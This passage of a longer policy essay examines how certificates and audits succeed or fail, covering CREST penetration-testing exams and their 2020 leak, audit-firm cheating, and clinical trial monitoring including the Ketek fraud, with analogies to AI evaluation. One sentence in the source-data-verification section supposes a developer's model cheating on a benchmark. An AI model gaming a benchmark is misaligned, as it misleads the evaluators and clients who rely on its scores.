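Consistent scores can still measure the wrong thing. iTnews' *Inside Australia's CREST proposal*, an older report, describes an early version of CREST's one-day Certified Tester examination. Candidates answered 90 multiple-choice questions without books or internet access, wrote three longer answers with both, and took a practical test. Adam Boileau, a penetration tester on the board of CREST New Zealand, failed it. He thought its technical level was not very high and that it really tested working fast without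 the internet, which testers seldom have to do. Another tester knew of experienced colleagues who had also failed, though both men supported the certification. An examination like this may fail competent people without being any better at screening out incompetent ones.

### The ladder of certificates

Britain's CHECK scheme approves firms and individuals to test government systems. CESG, the information security arm of the intelligence agency GCHQ, ran it until the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) took over. *Analysis and recommendations for standardization in penetration testing and vulnerability assessment* (Knowles, Baron and McGarr, 2015) reports that CESG originally examined testers itself on a practical "assault course" but could not meet demand. CESG then began accepting certificates from three outside issuers (CREST, Tigerscheme and the Cyber Scheme), and added a security clearance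 and some unpublished requirements. CREST says that GCHQ and the NCSC review and approve the examinations it uses for CHECK.

CREST became the largest of the three. *The Simulated Security Assessment Ecosystem* (Knowles, Baron and McGarr, 2016) describes CREST's levels at the time.

| CREST level | Estimated experience needed | Equivalent in CHECK |
|---|---|---|
| Practitioner | 2,500 hours | None |
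| Registered Tester | 6,000 hours | Team Member |
| Certified Tester (infrastructure or web applications) | 10,000 hours | Team Leader |
| STAR (long attacks that imitate a particular enemy) | No figure given | None |

At 1,700 working hours a year, the first three levels correspond to roughly one and a half, three and a half and six years of full-time work. An employer can therefore tell a beginner from someone fit to lead a team. A single pass mark would have either given both the same credential or excluded beginners.

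The American issuers of two other certificates chose opposite forms of examination. EC-Council's Certified Ethical Hacker (CEH) used only multiple-choice questions when Knowles and colleagues looked at it, although EC-Council has since added a separate practical exam. The exam for the Offensive Security Certified Professional (OSCP) is a practical in a virtual laboratory. Candidates have almost 24 hours to break into a set of machines, and another 24 hours to write a report explaining how they did it. A candidate who knows nothing has a one-in-four chance of guessing the answer to a question with four options, but almost no chance of breaking into a machine by luck.

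Knowles and colleagues placed CEH at the bottom of the entry level, yet it appeared frequently in job advertisements. OSCP was becoming more popular with British recruiters because of its rigorous laboratory examination, and American organisations asked for it more than any other certificate. Employers evidently noticed the difference in rigour to some extent, but a certificate can be widely recognised without providing much information about its holder's ability.

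CREST later agreed to let OSCP holders become Registered Testers if they paid a fee and passed a written examination within six months. CHECK did not accept certificates earned this way. Two people could therefore hold the same CREST certificate while only one could use it to apply for government work, so a client would have needed to ask how each had earned it.

CESG also tried to certify people without an examination. Under its Certified Professional scheme, candidates submitted evidence of their work, and one of three approved bodies reviewed it. Such evidence reflects the job more closely than answers given in a test centre, but candidates choose it themselves. Certification under the scheme did not count towards CHECK.

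### How buyers created the demand

Testers had a commercial reason to earn these certificates. British public bodies, including local councils, needed an IT Health Check under CHECK to join the Public Services Network, which connected them. A firm needed at least one Team Leader and one Team Member to do this work. In finance, the Bank of England and other authorities used CREST's STAR framework for simulated attacks on banks.

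The payment-card industry created demand for penetration testing through contracts. Its security standard, PCI DSS, requires companies that handle card payments to have a penetration test at least once a year and after any significant change to their systems, and companies that don't comply can face fines. The standard also requires quarterly automatic scans by firms that must first pass a trial on the card industry's own systems and recertify every year. PCI DSS set no certification requirement for penetration testers, but the industry's 2015 guidance recommended only two certifications for firms, CHECK and CREST.

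Purchasing rules can also improve the pool of candidates. Experienced testers quoted anonymously in iTnews' *Commendations and critiques* dismissed the CREST certificate as irrelevant to people like them, but a government contract that requires it gives them a reason to sit the examination.

But buyers who need a test to comply with a rule may not want a thorough one. One provider told Knowles and colleagues that clients were "just looking for a tick in the box" and resented it when testers found problems. Several organisations that needed CHECK tests believed that others were deliberately narrowing the scope of theirs, because the scheme penalised them for whatever the tester found. Two CHECK firms had heard the same thing. Certifying the tester doesn't solve this problem, because a council can still exclude its weakest server from the test.

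The government has not fully solved this problem. NCSC's *Assured CHECK Scheme Buyer's Guide* (2024) still urges customers not to treat the test as a "tick-box exercise" and to allow enough time to do it thoroughly. It also warns that the NCSC has not assessed any firm's ability to test specialist technology such as industrial control systems, so customers must check firms' claims of such expertise themselves. A hospital that hired a CHECK firm to test an AI tool would have to be at least as careful.

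### What clients and testers complained about

For their 2016 study, Knowles and colleagues interviewed 54 people, most of them in Britain. Of these, 32 came from firms that sold tests, 15 were clients, and the rest came from issuers, government and other coordinating bodies. The study divided each engagement into scoping, hands-on testing and reporting, and found the main failures in scoping and reporting.

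The first problem was that firms used "penetration test" to mean different things. Some attacked the weaknesses they found to see how far an intruder could get. Others normally only estimated whether an attack would work. Clients often couldn't tell these services apart, even when the firms had CHECK or CREST approval. One client said it almost felt as if "you need to be an expert yourself to buy an expert". Firms replied that clients didn't understand their own needs and chose mainly on price.

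Both complaints fit Akerlof's account of a market in which buyers cannot judge quality. The certificates did not solve the problem because they described the tester, while the client needed to know what work the tester would do. Eighteen providers and five clients wanted standard definitions of the services.

Opinions of the finished reports were worse. Providers were satisfied with their own reports but called other firms' "shocking" and "appalling". One client said that reports were often just the output of Nessus, an automatic scanning program, saved as a PDF. Firms also scored the seriousness of weaknesses on different scales, which made it hard for clients to compare reports or track their own progress.

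Small clients had the best opinion of the reports they received. Larger organisations, which usually had more technical staff, saw much more variation in quality. The small clients may have had simpler needs, but they were also less able to spot a bad report. As with home repairs, customer satisfaction is a poor guide to hidden faults.

Some of the failures were profitable for the providers. Only nine of the 32 providers said that they gave clients a proof of concept, such as a single command that would demonstrate the weakness. Clients without one usually had to pay the firm to test again because they could not check their own repairs. One provider called leaving this material out a "business decision". Only seven providers included any analysis of root causes. A better examination would hardly change these omissions, since the testers may already have known how to write a more useful report.

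These findings have limits. Because testers were hostile to standardising the hands-on phase, the researchers concentrated on the rest of the engagement, which made them more likely to find failures in scoping and reporting than in the hands-on work. They collected opinions and did not measure how many weaknesses testers missed. The study recommended new standards, and one of its three authors worked for the British Standards Institution, which publishes standards and was a partner in the research. Even so, clients and providers made the same complaints, and the providers had little to gain by criticising their own industry.

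The people interviewed strongly opposed a new standard for individual testers, arguing that techniques changed too quickly for a standards document to stay current. They also thought the existing issuers had done an excellent job of raising and assessing competence, and that Britain was ahead of the rest of the world. Of the 32 providers, 18 worked for CREST member companies, so many of those who praised the system already belonged to it.

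Many of them did want an independent professional body, like those in medicine or law, with the power to stop someone practising. Support came mainly from managers, while practitioners feared that such a body might one day control who could do security research. AI red-teamers could reasonably have the same fear, because some of the most useful work on AI safeguards comes from people no developer has hired.

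The argument about speed is stronger against a detailed standard than against examinations in general. An issuer can rewrite questions every few months, although each new version needs its own pass mark and reliability check. It could also test skills that change slowly, such as agreeing on the scope of a test or explaining the cause of a problem. OSCP does some of this by requiring a written report. But an examination cannot reproduce the pressures that come from clients and employers, such as a client who wants to hide its weakest server or an employer who allows two days for five days' work.

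Inspecting real work addresses these problems more directly. CESG reviewed CHECK reports for quality. The NCSC now samples them at random from a central store, but shares the results only with the firm. CREST did not audit its members' reports at the time of the study. Two providers thought it should, although client confidentiality would have made this difficult.

### The CREST leak

In August 2020 somebody posted two collections of files on GitHub and Dropbox. Many of the files carried the name of NCC Group, a large security company and CREST member. According to Computing's *NCC Group's internal training data*, the files offered step-by-step help with CREST examinations, and multiple-choice questions with answers also appeared online. One file contained the line "clone of the app exam so u can pass 1st time".

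CREST said at first that the collection held only a small amount of old, disused examination material. NCC Group described the files as a mix of its old training documents and content unrelated to the company. After a second batch appeared, CREST suspended its two Certified Tester examinations for up to a month, according to sources in The Register's *CREST cancels two UK infosec accreditation exams* (2020).

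CREST's chairman, Mark Turner, was a director at NCC Group. The Register's *CREST exam cheat-sheet scandal* (2020) reported that he stood aside and that the head of another security firm temporarily replaced him. CREST appointed a former police officer to investigate, and the NCSC made its own inquiries.

The investigation lasted a year. Muncaster's *CREST Concludes Investigation and Responds to NCC Group Exam Leak Scandal* reports that the investigator interviewed 22 people in confidence and reviewed about 400 files, 25 of which had concerning content. CREST concluded that some NCC Group employees and candidates had broken its code of conduct and non-disclosure agreements on two occasions between 2012 and 2014. One employee had improperly discussed the examinations, and another person had written notes based on them.

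CREST held NCC Group "vicariously responsible" as the employer but found no evidence that the company had known about or approved the breaches. Because the company's conduct fell short of the threshold for expulsion, CREST instead imposed new security and process requirements. NCC Group (2021) accepted them and stressed that the investigation had found no evidence that any of its candidates had gained an unfair advantage. According to PortSwigger's *CREST investigation holds NCC Group responsible amid cheating scandal*, nobody ever established who had posted the files.

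PortSwigger reports that CREST saw no "anomalies" suggesting that NCC Group's candidates had benefited from an unfair advantage. This finding deserves some caution, because whether anomalies would have been visible depends on how many candidates there were. Suppose NCC Group had sent 100 people, 60% of whom would normally pass. Chance alone could easily move the number of passes by nine or ten, so a few successful cheats would not have stood out. CREST may have had better evidence than pass rates, but outsiders could not check it.

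CREST told members in an email, quoted in The Register's *CREST* (2020), that it had retired the leaked material during a process that ran from June 2018 to July 2020. If the notes dated from 2012 to 2014, some of the questions may have stayed in use for four years or more after somebody wrote them down. An honest investigation might find no proof that anyone used the leaked material, but its use would be hard to rule out.

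Even a partial leak can let a candidate pass who would otherwise fail by a wide margin. Suppose the pass mark is 66%, as in the Angoff example, and a candidate would normally score 45%. If she has memorised the answers to 40 questions out of 100, she gets those right and 45% of the other 60, for a total of 67, and passes. The judges set the mark for people who had not seen the questions, so it is too low for candidates who have.

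### The argument over CREST's governance

CREST's president, Ian Glover, called the response "entirely proportionate". The investigator had no earlier connection with CREST, NCC Group or the security industry. Since its founding, CREST had charged all members the same fee, regardless of size, to avoid conflicts of interest. Expelling a company for something a few employees had done six or more years earlier, apparently without its approval, would have been harsh. CREST also promised clearer guidance on training and began requiring members to make declarations about their training material.

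Critics objected that the industry was judging one of its largest firms. The panel that considered the investigator's report and recommended what to do was made up of NCC Group's industry peers, elected to CREST's executive by its member companies. Glover presented this as a safeguard. Before the leak, a few of the people Knowles and colleagues interviewed had complained that such schemes lacked independence from the industry.

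CREST then withheld the investigator's full report. In a statement in The Register's *We'd love to report on the outcome of the CREST exam cheatsheet* (2021), it argued that witnesses had spoken in confidence and would lose their protection if the report was published. This is a serious reason, especially in a small profession where readers might recognise a witness from a few details, but it doesn't explain why CREST could not publish the statistics behind its finding on unfair advantage. The organisers of the Pwnie Awards, satirical prizes for failures in computer security, called the investigation "botched" in *The 2021 Pwnie Nominee For Most Epic Fail* (2021).

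Brian Honan, a security consultant whom Muncaster interviewed, criticised the industry more broadly for lacking any way to hold certification bodies accountable when they ran their schemes badly. The training and certification company SANS suggested that accreditation bodies should audit certification bodies frequently. Under CREST's *Conflict of Interest/Impartiality Policy* (2026), staff and assessors must disclose their outside interests in writing, and CREST keeps a register of its Council members' interests. Disclosure makes conflicts visible, but companies can still elect the people who decide their cases.

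This does not prove that NCC Group captured CREST. The chairman stood aside, and the investigator may have been entirely right. But the case exposes a weakness in the reputational penalty that keeps Strausz's certifier honest. Critics of CREST could not switch to another issuer if a contract required CREST's certificate. In 2021, The Register still described CREST as the gatekeeper for security-critical government work. Government purchasing had made the certificate valuable, and it probably also protected CREST from some of the consequences of losing trust. A government that names an issuer in its contracts should therefore keep the right to see investigation reports and to approve a rival issuer.

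### Cheating at audit firms, and with AI

Regulators have confirmed far more extensive cheating at the large audit firms. In 2019 KPMG's American firm agreed to pay the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) $50 million, partly because its auditors had shared answers to internal training tests. Some had changed a number in a web link to lower the pass mark, and a few passed with less than a quarter of their answers right. In 2022 Ernst & Young paid the SEC $100 million. Forty-nine of its staff had sent or received answers to ethics examinations that accountants took to obtain a licence, and hundreds more had cheated on other courses. In 2024 the American audit regulator fined KPMG's Dutch firm $25 million after more than 500 people, including senior partners, shared answers over five years.

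Most of the people in these cases were already working as auditors, and many could probably have passed honestly. They may have seen the tests as a formality to get through between client jobs. Their employers had a conflict of interest, because a firm that catches its own staff cheating has fewer qualified people to send to clients. NCC Group would have had a similar interest in its testers passing first time.

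American regulators could demand documents from the audit firms and published their findings, whereas CREST's investigator had to encourage people to come forward, and the public never saw his report. So the CREST case may look smaller partly because less became known.

AI lets candidates cheat without an accomplice or a leaked paper. The Guardian reported in February 2026 that KPMG Australia had fined a partner A$10,000 for using AI to cheat in an internal course on AI, and had caught more than two dozen staff using AI in internal tests since the previous July. The Association of Chartered Certified Accountants, which examines accountants around the world, decided to end most remote examinations from March 2026 because it could no longer keep up with cheating methods.

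The draft of the new ISO standard required issuers to guard against cheating in general by confirming each candidate's identity, keeping out unauthorised aids, looking for signs of cheating in the results and supervising examinations live unless they could show that other measures were enough. It also required them to treat training and certifying people within one organisation as a threat to impartiality. The new section on AI in the 2026 edition covers the issuer's own use of AI in the certification process, not cheating. The draft required human oversight of that use, checks by experts and disclosure to candidates.

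Examining AI evaluators poses an extra problem because they use AI in their ordinary work. Banning AI from the examination would repeat the mistake that Boileau complained about when CREST took away internet access, but if the issuer allows it, a weak candidate may hand in a good answer without understanding it. The issuer could let candidates use AI under supervision and then ask each one why they trusted the result. Questioning 1,000 candidates for half an hour each would take 500 hours of an experienced examiner's time, and CESG had to give up its own practical examination because it could not meet demand.

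## The training certificate and the routine check: clinical research monitoring

A good practical examination takes so much of experienced people's time that a young profession may settle for a short course and a standard checklist instead. Clinical research has relied on both for decades, and researchers have tested the checklist in randomised trials.

### What a monitor does

A large drug trial runs at dozens or hundreds of hospitals and clinics, called sites. At each site a doctor known as the principal investigator recruits patients, treats them according to a written plan (the protocol) and sends data to the sponsor, the company or institution responsible for the trial. The sponsor rarely sees patients, so it relies on monitors, also called clinical research associates, who visit the sites and report what they find.

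A monitor confirms that the patients exist, signed consent forms before joining, and met the protocol's entry criteria. She compares the reported data with the medical records, looks at how the pharmacy handles the drug, and checks that staff have reported serious side effects. She seldom has time to check everything. Stenning, Cragg and colleagues (2018), in *Triggered or routine site monitoring visits for randomised controlled trials*, studied three British cancer trials. On a typical visit, monitors compared data with records for four patients and read about 40 consent forms. Visits also let monitors train staff and build rapport with them (*Assessing the potential for prevention or earlier detection of on-site monitoring findings*).

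Some monitors work for the sponsor or for a university trials unit. Many work for a contract research organisation, a firm the sponsor hires to run parts of the trial. Either way, the monitor reports to an organisation that usually wants the trial to succeed.

Monitors and site staff follow good clinical practice (GCP), an international standard for running trials. GCP aims to protect patients' rights and safety and to make the results reliable. The International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), which brings together medicines regulators and the drug industry, publishes it as a guideline called E6.

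### The short course and the longer examinations

Staff usually show they know GCP by taking a short course, often online and a few hours long, that ends with a multiple-choice quiz. The ICH guideline asks for suitable education, training and experience, but does not name a certificate. Since 2017, however, the US National Institutes of Health has expected staff on the trials it funds to take GCP training and refresh it every three years. Drug companies also commonly ask for a certificate before a site can start, so most people in the field now need the training to work.

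If people can retake the quiz until they pass, nearly everyone gets the certificate. The pass rates of competent and incompetent candidates (s and f in the Bayes calculation) are then both close to 100%, so the certificate hardly changes the odds that its holder is competent. The training is still useful, because a nurse who has taken the course has at least heard that patients must date their own signatures, and cannot easily plead ignorance later. The Clinical Trials Transformation Initiative, a partnership founded by Duke University and the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), holds that GCP training alone does not qualify someone to conduct a trial. It recommends that sponsors also consider experience and fit training to the protocol.

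Two American societies offer more demanding certificates. The Association of Clinical Research Professionals (ACRP) has separate ones for monitors, for the coordinators who manage trials at the sites, and for principal investigators. A monitor normally needs about 3,000 hours of relevant work, or fewer with approved training, before taking a multiple-choice examination. That is slightly more than the 2,500 hours CREST expected at its lowest level. The Society of Clinical Research Associates (SOCRA) has one certificate for all these roles, normally asks for about two years' experience, and also examines by multiple choice. Multiple-choice questions can test whether a candidate knows how quickly a site must report a serious side effect, but they are much less suited to testing whether she would notice that a site was reporting too few side effects.

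Both certificates are voluntary. The FDA sets no minimum training for principal investigators and does not require certification, according to *Does PI Certification Make a Difference?*. One supporter of certification told ACRP that he had once expected the FDA to make it compulsory because investigators broke the rules so often (*Is Certification Key to Stemming the PI 'One and Done' Phenomenon?*, ACRP, 2019).

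### Whether certified people do better

The same ACRP article quotes research concluding that certified investigators perform better on FDA inspections than uncertified ones. ACRP's *Study* (2019) names two earlier studies of performance, by J. M. Hausler in 2009 and David Vulcano in 2012. Hausler looked back at four trials by one sponsor, with 1,400 patients, and Vulcano used the FDA's inspection results. Vulcano had an interest in the result, since the participant list in MRCT Center's *Standardizing and Measuring PI and Site Qualifications* (2012) gives ACRP as his affiliation.

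ACRP also reported its own early results, in which certified investigators and coordinators had fewer protocol deviations and recruited more patients. High recruitment is a doubtful sign of quality, since the doctor who went to prison in the Ketek case, described below, had recruited more patients than anyone else in her trial.

Inspections are also difficult to use as a measure. *U.S. Food and Drug Administration inspections of clinical investigators* (2014) counts 9,481 inspections between 1977 and 2009, or about 290 a year nationwide, so most investigators had no recent inspection to compare. The FDA also does not choose sites at random.

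Hodges (2017), in the thesis *Certified Principal Investigator (CPI) Certification as a Predictor*, found a strong association between passing ACRP's examination and the number of major and critical protocol deviations per patient, with an effect size of 0.86 standard deviations. If the figures are normally distributed, a randomly chosen investigator with the certificate would do better than a randomly chosen one without it about 73% of the time. That difference is large, but protocols vary so much that differences between trials could produce one of that size. Brosteanu, Schwarz and colleagues (2017), in *Risk-adapted monitoring is not inferior to extensive on-site monitoring*, audited 11 trials and found that the share of patients with at least one major problem ranged from 18% to 99%. Hodges called for a larger experiment that better limits self-selection.

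Self-selection matters less to a sponsor choosing an investigator than to a regulator deciding whether to require certification. Suppose that 300 of 1,000 investigators are careful and have a 5% chance of a bad inspection, while the other 700 have a 15% chance. Half of the careful investigators and a tenth of the others get certified, and the examination teaches them nothing. Certified investigators will then have bad inspections 8% of the time and uncertified ones 13% of the time. A sponsor choosing between two investigators can sensibly use that difference, just as an employer could in Spence's model. But if a regulator required the certificate and everyone could eventually pass, the overall rate would stay at 12%. Hodges suggested that regulators should consider requiring certification if further research confirmed the result, but only an experiment, or something close to one, could justify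 that step.

All these studies concern the people who run trials. Monitors are more like AI evaluators because they check other people's work, but nobody seems to have published a comparison of what certified and uncertified monitors miss.

### Checking every figure

Source data verification means comparing the data a site reported with the original records. If a patient's notes give a blood pressure of 142 but the trial database has 124, the monitor asks the site to correct it. For years, many sponsors had monitors check every figure for every patient. *Source Data Verification (SDV) quality in clinical research* cites estimates that this work takes 46% of monitors' time on site and accounts for 25% to 40% of the cost of a trial.

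The practice suited everyone who had to prove they had been diligent. A monitor could record how many pages she had verified, and a sponsor could tell a regulator that it had checked 100% of its data. Given Power's account of auditing, we would expect this preference for work that is easy to count.

In 2014 Sheetz and colleagues analysed 1,168 trials to see what sponsors gained by paying for source data verification. Sites changed 3.7% of the data after first entering them, but verification accounted for changes to only 1.1% of the data. Attributing changes to verification takes care, because sites correct data for other reasons in the same months. *Systematic data capture reduces the need for source data verification* relied on a search of audit logs and visit reports to decide which changes verification had caused.

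Random errors in 1% of recorded outcomes hardly affect a trial's result. Suppose 30% of patients on the old drug relapse and 20% on the new one, a difference of 10 percentage points. If staff record the wrong outcome for a random 1% of patients in each group, the figures become 30.4% and 20.6%, and the difference shrinks to 9.8 points. Brosteanu and colleagues cite two publications in which corrections from verification changed trial outcomes only minimally. Near the end of a British trial of 533 patients with advanced cancer, the managers decided to verify everything. *The Value of Source Data Verification in a Cancer Clinical Trial* examines the effect directly by comparing the verified data with the unverified.

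Verifying trial data can take a great deal of work. *Impact of retrospective data verification to prepare the ICON6 trial* reports that monitors spent 594 working days visiting 63 sites to verify the data of 486 patients, or 1.2 days per patient, and raised 3,253 queries. A separate quality check of 7,686 key figures found 36 errors, a rate of 0.47%. But 30 of the 36 concerned the reporting of serious adverse events (medical problems such as a hospital admission, whether or not the drug caused them), equivalent to 5% of the 571 events. The overall error rate can therefore be low even when the rate is much higher in the data that matter most for safety.

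Verification also has a limit that more hours cannot remove, because it only checks whether two records agree. If a doctor invents a symptom, writes it in the notes and copies it correctly into the trial database, the monitor will find a perfect match.

This makes source data verification a fairly clear case of box-ticking, at least when monitors check every figure regardless of importance. An AI evaluator could do the same by confirming that a developer copied every benchmark score correctly into its report without asking whether the model cheated on the benchmark.

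### What happened when monitors checked less

In the ADAMON study, Brosteanu and colleagues randomly assigned 213 sites in 11 non-commercial trials to extensive monitoring or a lighter, risk-adapted approach. Monitors verified all the data for every patient at the extensively monitored sites. At the others, they still confirmed every patient's existence and consent but checked other key data for only a fifth or a half of patients, depending on the trial's risks and how well the site was doing. Extensive monitoring took 2.7 times as many hours on site.

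Independent auditors then examined the files of 1,618 patients without knowing which kind of monitoring each site had received. They found at least one uncorrected major breach of GCP in 64% of the patients under extensive monitoring and 59% of those under lighter monitoring. After adjusting for differences between trials and sites, the odds of a major finding under lighter monitoring were 0.96 times those under extensive monitoring (95% confidence interval 0.67 to 1.39). The researchers had decided beforehand to tolerate an odds ratio of up to 1.82, a generous limit chosen when they expected problems in only 5% to 10% of patients. The confidence interval is more reassuring, since it implies that extensive monitoring could have prevented problems in at most about 8 patients in 100.

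The auditors' work also provides an estimate of what monitors miss, which is very rare in this field. Monitors and auditors both examined the consent process for 1,402 patients. At least one of the two groups found a fault in 508 cases, and the monitors had caught 432 of these, or 85%. The rates were similar under the two approaches. Having someone else repeat part of an audit is called a backcheck, and this one measures the monitors' performance more directly than any certificate could.

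Extensive monitoring did better in one important respect, the reporting of serious adverse events. The auditors identified 290 that sites had reported late or not at all. Under extensive monitoring, 18% of these events had never reached the sponsor, compared with 31% under the lighter approach. The study was not designed to test this difference, but it would be expected if monitors who read every file find hospital admissions that nobody had mentioned. ADAMON also left out high-risk trials, where its designers would have wanted nearly full monitoring.

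Neither approach seemed to prevent problems. Sites made no fewer mistakes with later patients than with earlier ones, although visits were supposed to teach the sites. Brosteanu and colleagues blamed many of the breaches on needlessly complicated protocols and noticed that in some trials people reacted so weakly to monitors' findings that systematic problems continued.

A sponsor could save more by visiting only the sites that remote checks flag as suspicious. Stenning and colleagues tested this approach in the TEMPER study. Staff at a central office scored sites on warning signs such as missing forms, slow answers to queries and unusual numbers of serious adverse events. The researchers matched 42 high-scoring sites with 42 similar low-scoring sites, and monitors visited all 84.

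| Visits with at least one new major or critical finding | High-scoring sites | Low-scoring sites |
|---|---|---|
| All findings | 88% | 81% |
| Leaving out failures to renew consent | 86% | 60% |
| Leaving out all consent findings | 69% | 45% |

The warning signs barely distinguished the two groups on the measure chosen in advance. They did better when the researchers excluded failures to get patients to sign consent forms again after minor changes to the information about side effects. That analysis deserves some weight because a review committee had recommended it before the researchers first analysed the results. The committee's members worked at the trials unit that ran the study, but they did not know which sites had the high scores. However, monitors read more consent forms at the high-scoring sites, which may have exaggerated the difference. The low-scoring sites also had substantial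 problems. Across all the visits, monitors found 25 major cases of unreported serious adverse events or other notable events, and 12 of unreported endpoints, the outcomes that a trial exists to measure. A sponsor that skipped every low-scoring site would have missed some of these.

In the START trial of HIV treatment, all sites had central monitoring and did their own quality checks, and the organisers randomly chose some to receive a yearly visit as well. The visits uncovered more violations, mostly in consent paperwork, but were expensive. A 2021 Cochrane review of monitoring methods found only eight eligible studies. It concluded that risk-based monitoring probably makes little or no difference to the number of major findings compared with extensive visits, but the evidence on other approaches was less certain.

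### The new rules on risk

Regulators had already begun to move away from the older approach, which *Generating evidence on a risk-based monitoring approach in the academic setting* describes as intensive visits and full verification whatever the risks of the trial. In 2016 the ICH advised sponsors to set priorities according to risk. The third revision of the guideline, E6(R3), which the ICH adopted in January 2025, bases the whole standard on this idea. Sponsors must identify which features of a trial are critical to patients' safety and to the reliability of the results, then design the trial to protect those features and concentrate monitoring on what could go wrong with them. Monitors can work on site, remotely, or centrally by looking for unusual patterns in the combined data.

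This is more sensible than checking every blood pressure, but it takes more skill. Almost anyone can learn to compare two numbers, but a short course cannot supply the judgement needed to decide which numbers matter and recognise that a pattern is odd. Monitors can also more easily do too little and call it a risk-based approach, since an outsider can no longer count the pages verified. The equivalent in AI evaluation would be a tester who spends most of her 30 hours on the two or three failures that could hurt a patient. Her client would have to trust her reasons for leaving the rest alone.

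### Ketek: the monitors noticed

In 2001 the drug company Aventis began Study 3014, a safety trial comparing its new antibiotic Ketek with an established one. It planned to recruit 24,000 patients through ordinary doctors' practices and hired PPD, a contract research organisation, to monitor the practices. Doctors received $400 per patient.

Anne Kirkman Campbell, a doctor working alone in Gadsden, Alabama, had never taken part in an FDA-regulated trial. She enrolled 407 patients in three months. The protocol recommended no more than 50 per site, although Aventis told PPD in December 2001 that sites could enroll up to 500. Another site in the same town enrolled 12.

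Ann Marie Cisneros, a senior monitor at PPD, visited in February 2002. Six years later, she told Congress that every consent form she reviewed had a discrepancy and that one was a blatant forgery (House Committee on Energy and Commerce, *Ketek Clinical Study Fraud*, 2008). PPD's staff had also found suspicious patterns in the data, and they went through their concerns with Aventis in a conference call on 4 March. FDA's *Warning Letter* (2007) describes what happened next.

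| What PPD reported | What Aventis did |
|---|---|
| Blood results so alike that they might have come from one sample | A statistician compared the site with two other busy sites, found the same pattern at one of them, and concluded that a systematic problem was unlikely |
| On many days, 10 to 15 or more patients enrolled within seconds or a minute of each other | Asked the doctor, who said that she had enrolled patients in batches when she was short of the drug |
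| A patient's signature that seemed to be in the study coordinator's handwriting | Left it until October, just before an FDA inspection |
| Records that did not show that patients had the illness under study | Asked the doctor to explain her record-keeping, and noted that the extent of the disease was "not critical" |
| No side effects reported for the first 360 patients | Did not follow up adequately, in the FDA's view |

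Douglas Loveland, an FDA agent, told the hearing that Aventis had needed a traffic cop and had called a mathematician. The statistician's reasoning about the blood results was poor, because two sites that show the same suspicious pattern may both have a problem. PPD's analysis, reported in an internal email, also found suspiciously similar results at the second site. The statistician also checked whether the patients' birth dates contained too many of the digits that forgers tend to favour. That test might catch invented people, but not a doctor who used the details of real people who were not taking part.

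The routine check also fell short. The plan required monitors to verify the records of 25% of patients, but by the time of the call PPD and Aventis had done this for only 49 of the 407, or 12%. After the last patient had finished, they dealt with the faults by writing more than 125 "memos to file". These notes described each problem, and many recorded that somebody had retrained the doctor, but they did not make the data any more reliable. An Aventis manager admitted to the FDA that training her at that stage had little value.

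Aventis submitted the results in July 2002. The FDA discovered the fraud during its own routine inspection that October. Kirkman Campbell pleaded guilty to mail fraud over a patient who did not exist, and a court sent her to prison for 57 months. The FDA inspected eight of the trial's sites in all and considered the data from four unreliable.

### Why competence was not enough

PPD's monitors did the difficult part of their job well. "They hire PPD to pick it up, and PPD picked it up," Loveland said. A harder exam or another GCP course would have made very little difference, because the sponsor didn't pass the information on.

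PPD's chief executive, Fred Eshelman, explained to the committee that American regulations let a sponsor transfer its duties to a contractor in writing, and that the sponsor keeps any duty it does not transfer. PPD had to report a non-compliant doctor to Aventis, but it had no authority to remove her or to report her to the FDA. Aventis had to either bring her into compliance or end her participation, and it had to notify the FDA only if it ended her participation. The rules therefore gave a sponsor that wanted to avoid the regulator's attention a reason to keep writing memos instead of removing the doctor.

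During her visit, Cisneros also telephoned Copernicus, the independent review board responsible for protecting the trial's patients, although monitors did not normally do this. She remembered its president, Sharon Hill Price, preferring to wait and see what Aventis did, but Price denied that they had ever spoken. Copernicus eventually found a junior employee's note of the call in an electronic folder. Nobody had passed it on. Three months after the site's work had ended, Copernicus also received 83 memos about the site, but it did not read them because its policy was not to review protocol violations.

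After Cisneros left PPD, the firm's lawyers called her twice. By her account, they reminded her of her confidentiality agreement and advised her not to talk to the FDA without Aventis's approval and PPD's lawyers present.

Paul Chew, speaking for the company that had since taken over Aventis, said that Aventis had submitted the study in good faith and had made more than 165 phone calls about the site but could not confirm fraud. He added that the FDA's criminal investigators had powers that a sponsor lacks. Loveland accepted that he could not prove beyond reasonable doubt that Aventis knew the data were false, and prosecutors declined to bring a case. But he thought that the company had asked the wrong question, because the FDA needed reliable data and sloppy data would have been unacceptable even if everyone had been honest. Chew also said he wished that Aventis had phoned the FDA.

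The reporting route matters so much because a serious fault gets corrected only if a monitor finds it and somebody with the power to act does so. Suppose monitors find 80% of serious faults and sponsors act on 30% of those, so that 24% get corrected. Better training that raised detection to 95% would bring the total to only 28.5%. If sponsors instead acted on 60% of what the same monitors found, the total would be 48%. These figures are invented, but any profession whose findings are often not acted on will gain more from improving the response to findings than from improving detection.

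A direct line to the regulator would have helped, though it would not have guaranteed action. In 2003 another FDA agent, Robert West, recommended inspecting every site with more than 100 patients, about 70 in all. The agency did not follow his recommendation, and it did not open an investigation into Aventis until 2006. Regulators also have good reason not to want every suspicion reported to them. Study 3014 had more than 1,800 investigators, a rumour can ruin an honest doctor, and confidentiality protects patients as well as companies. A workable rule might let a monitor take a serious concern to the regulator once the sponsor has had a fixed time to answer it in writing. The rule might also make any contract that forbids this unenforceable.

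AI evaluators often work under similar restrictions. METR's agreement with OpenAI, for example, let the company block some conclusions. If Helen Marsh found that a hospital's tool was reporting tumours that did not exist, and her contract allowed her to tell only the firm that had built it, her certificate would not help the patients unless that firm acted.

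## Who pays the auditor: factory, environmental and sustainability audits

The doctors in the Ketek trial had no say over who monitored them, but factories and polluting plants often choose and pay their own auditors. Researchers have measured how this affects the auditors' reports and, in one Indian state, what happens when someone else pays.

### How a factory comes to be audited

Suppose a German retailer buys jeans from a factory in Pakistan. The retailer's code of conduct bans child labour, limits working hours and requires clear fire exits. An audit company sends a small team, which walks round the factory, compares the payroll with the timesheets and interviews some workers. The team lists the violations it found, the factory promises to correct them, and the retailer decides whether to keep buying.

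The retailer or the factory may pay for the visit. A factory that wants a certificate it can show to any buyer usually hires an accredited certification body itself.

Pressure can distort an audit at every step. A factory that picks its own auditor can choose a lenient one, or bargain the fee down until a thorough visit would lose the auditor money. If it knows the date of the visit, it can tell its youngest workers to stay at home so the auditor won't see them. Auditors who return every year may become friendly with the managers, and some managers offer bribes. The retailer buying the goods also has mixed motives, because it fears a scandal but has promised its shops stock by a deadline.

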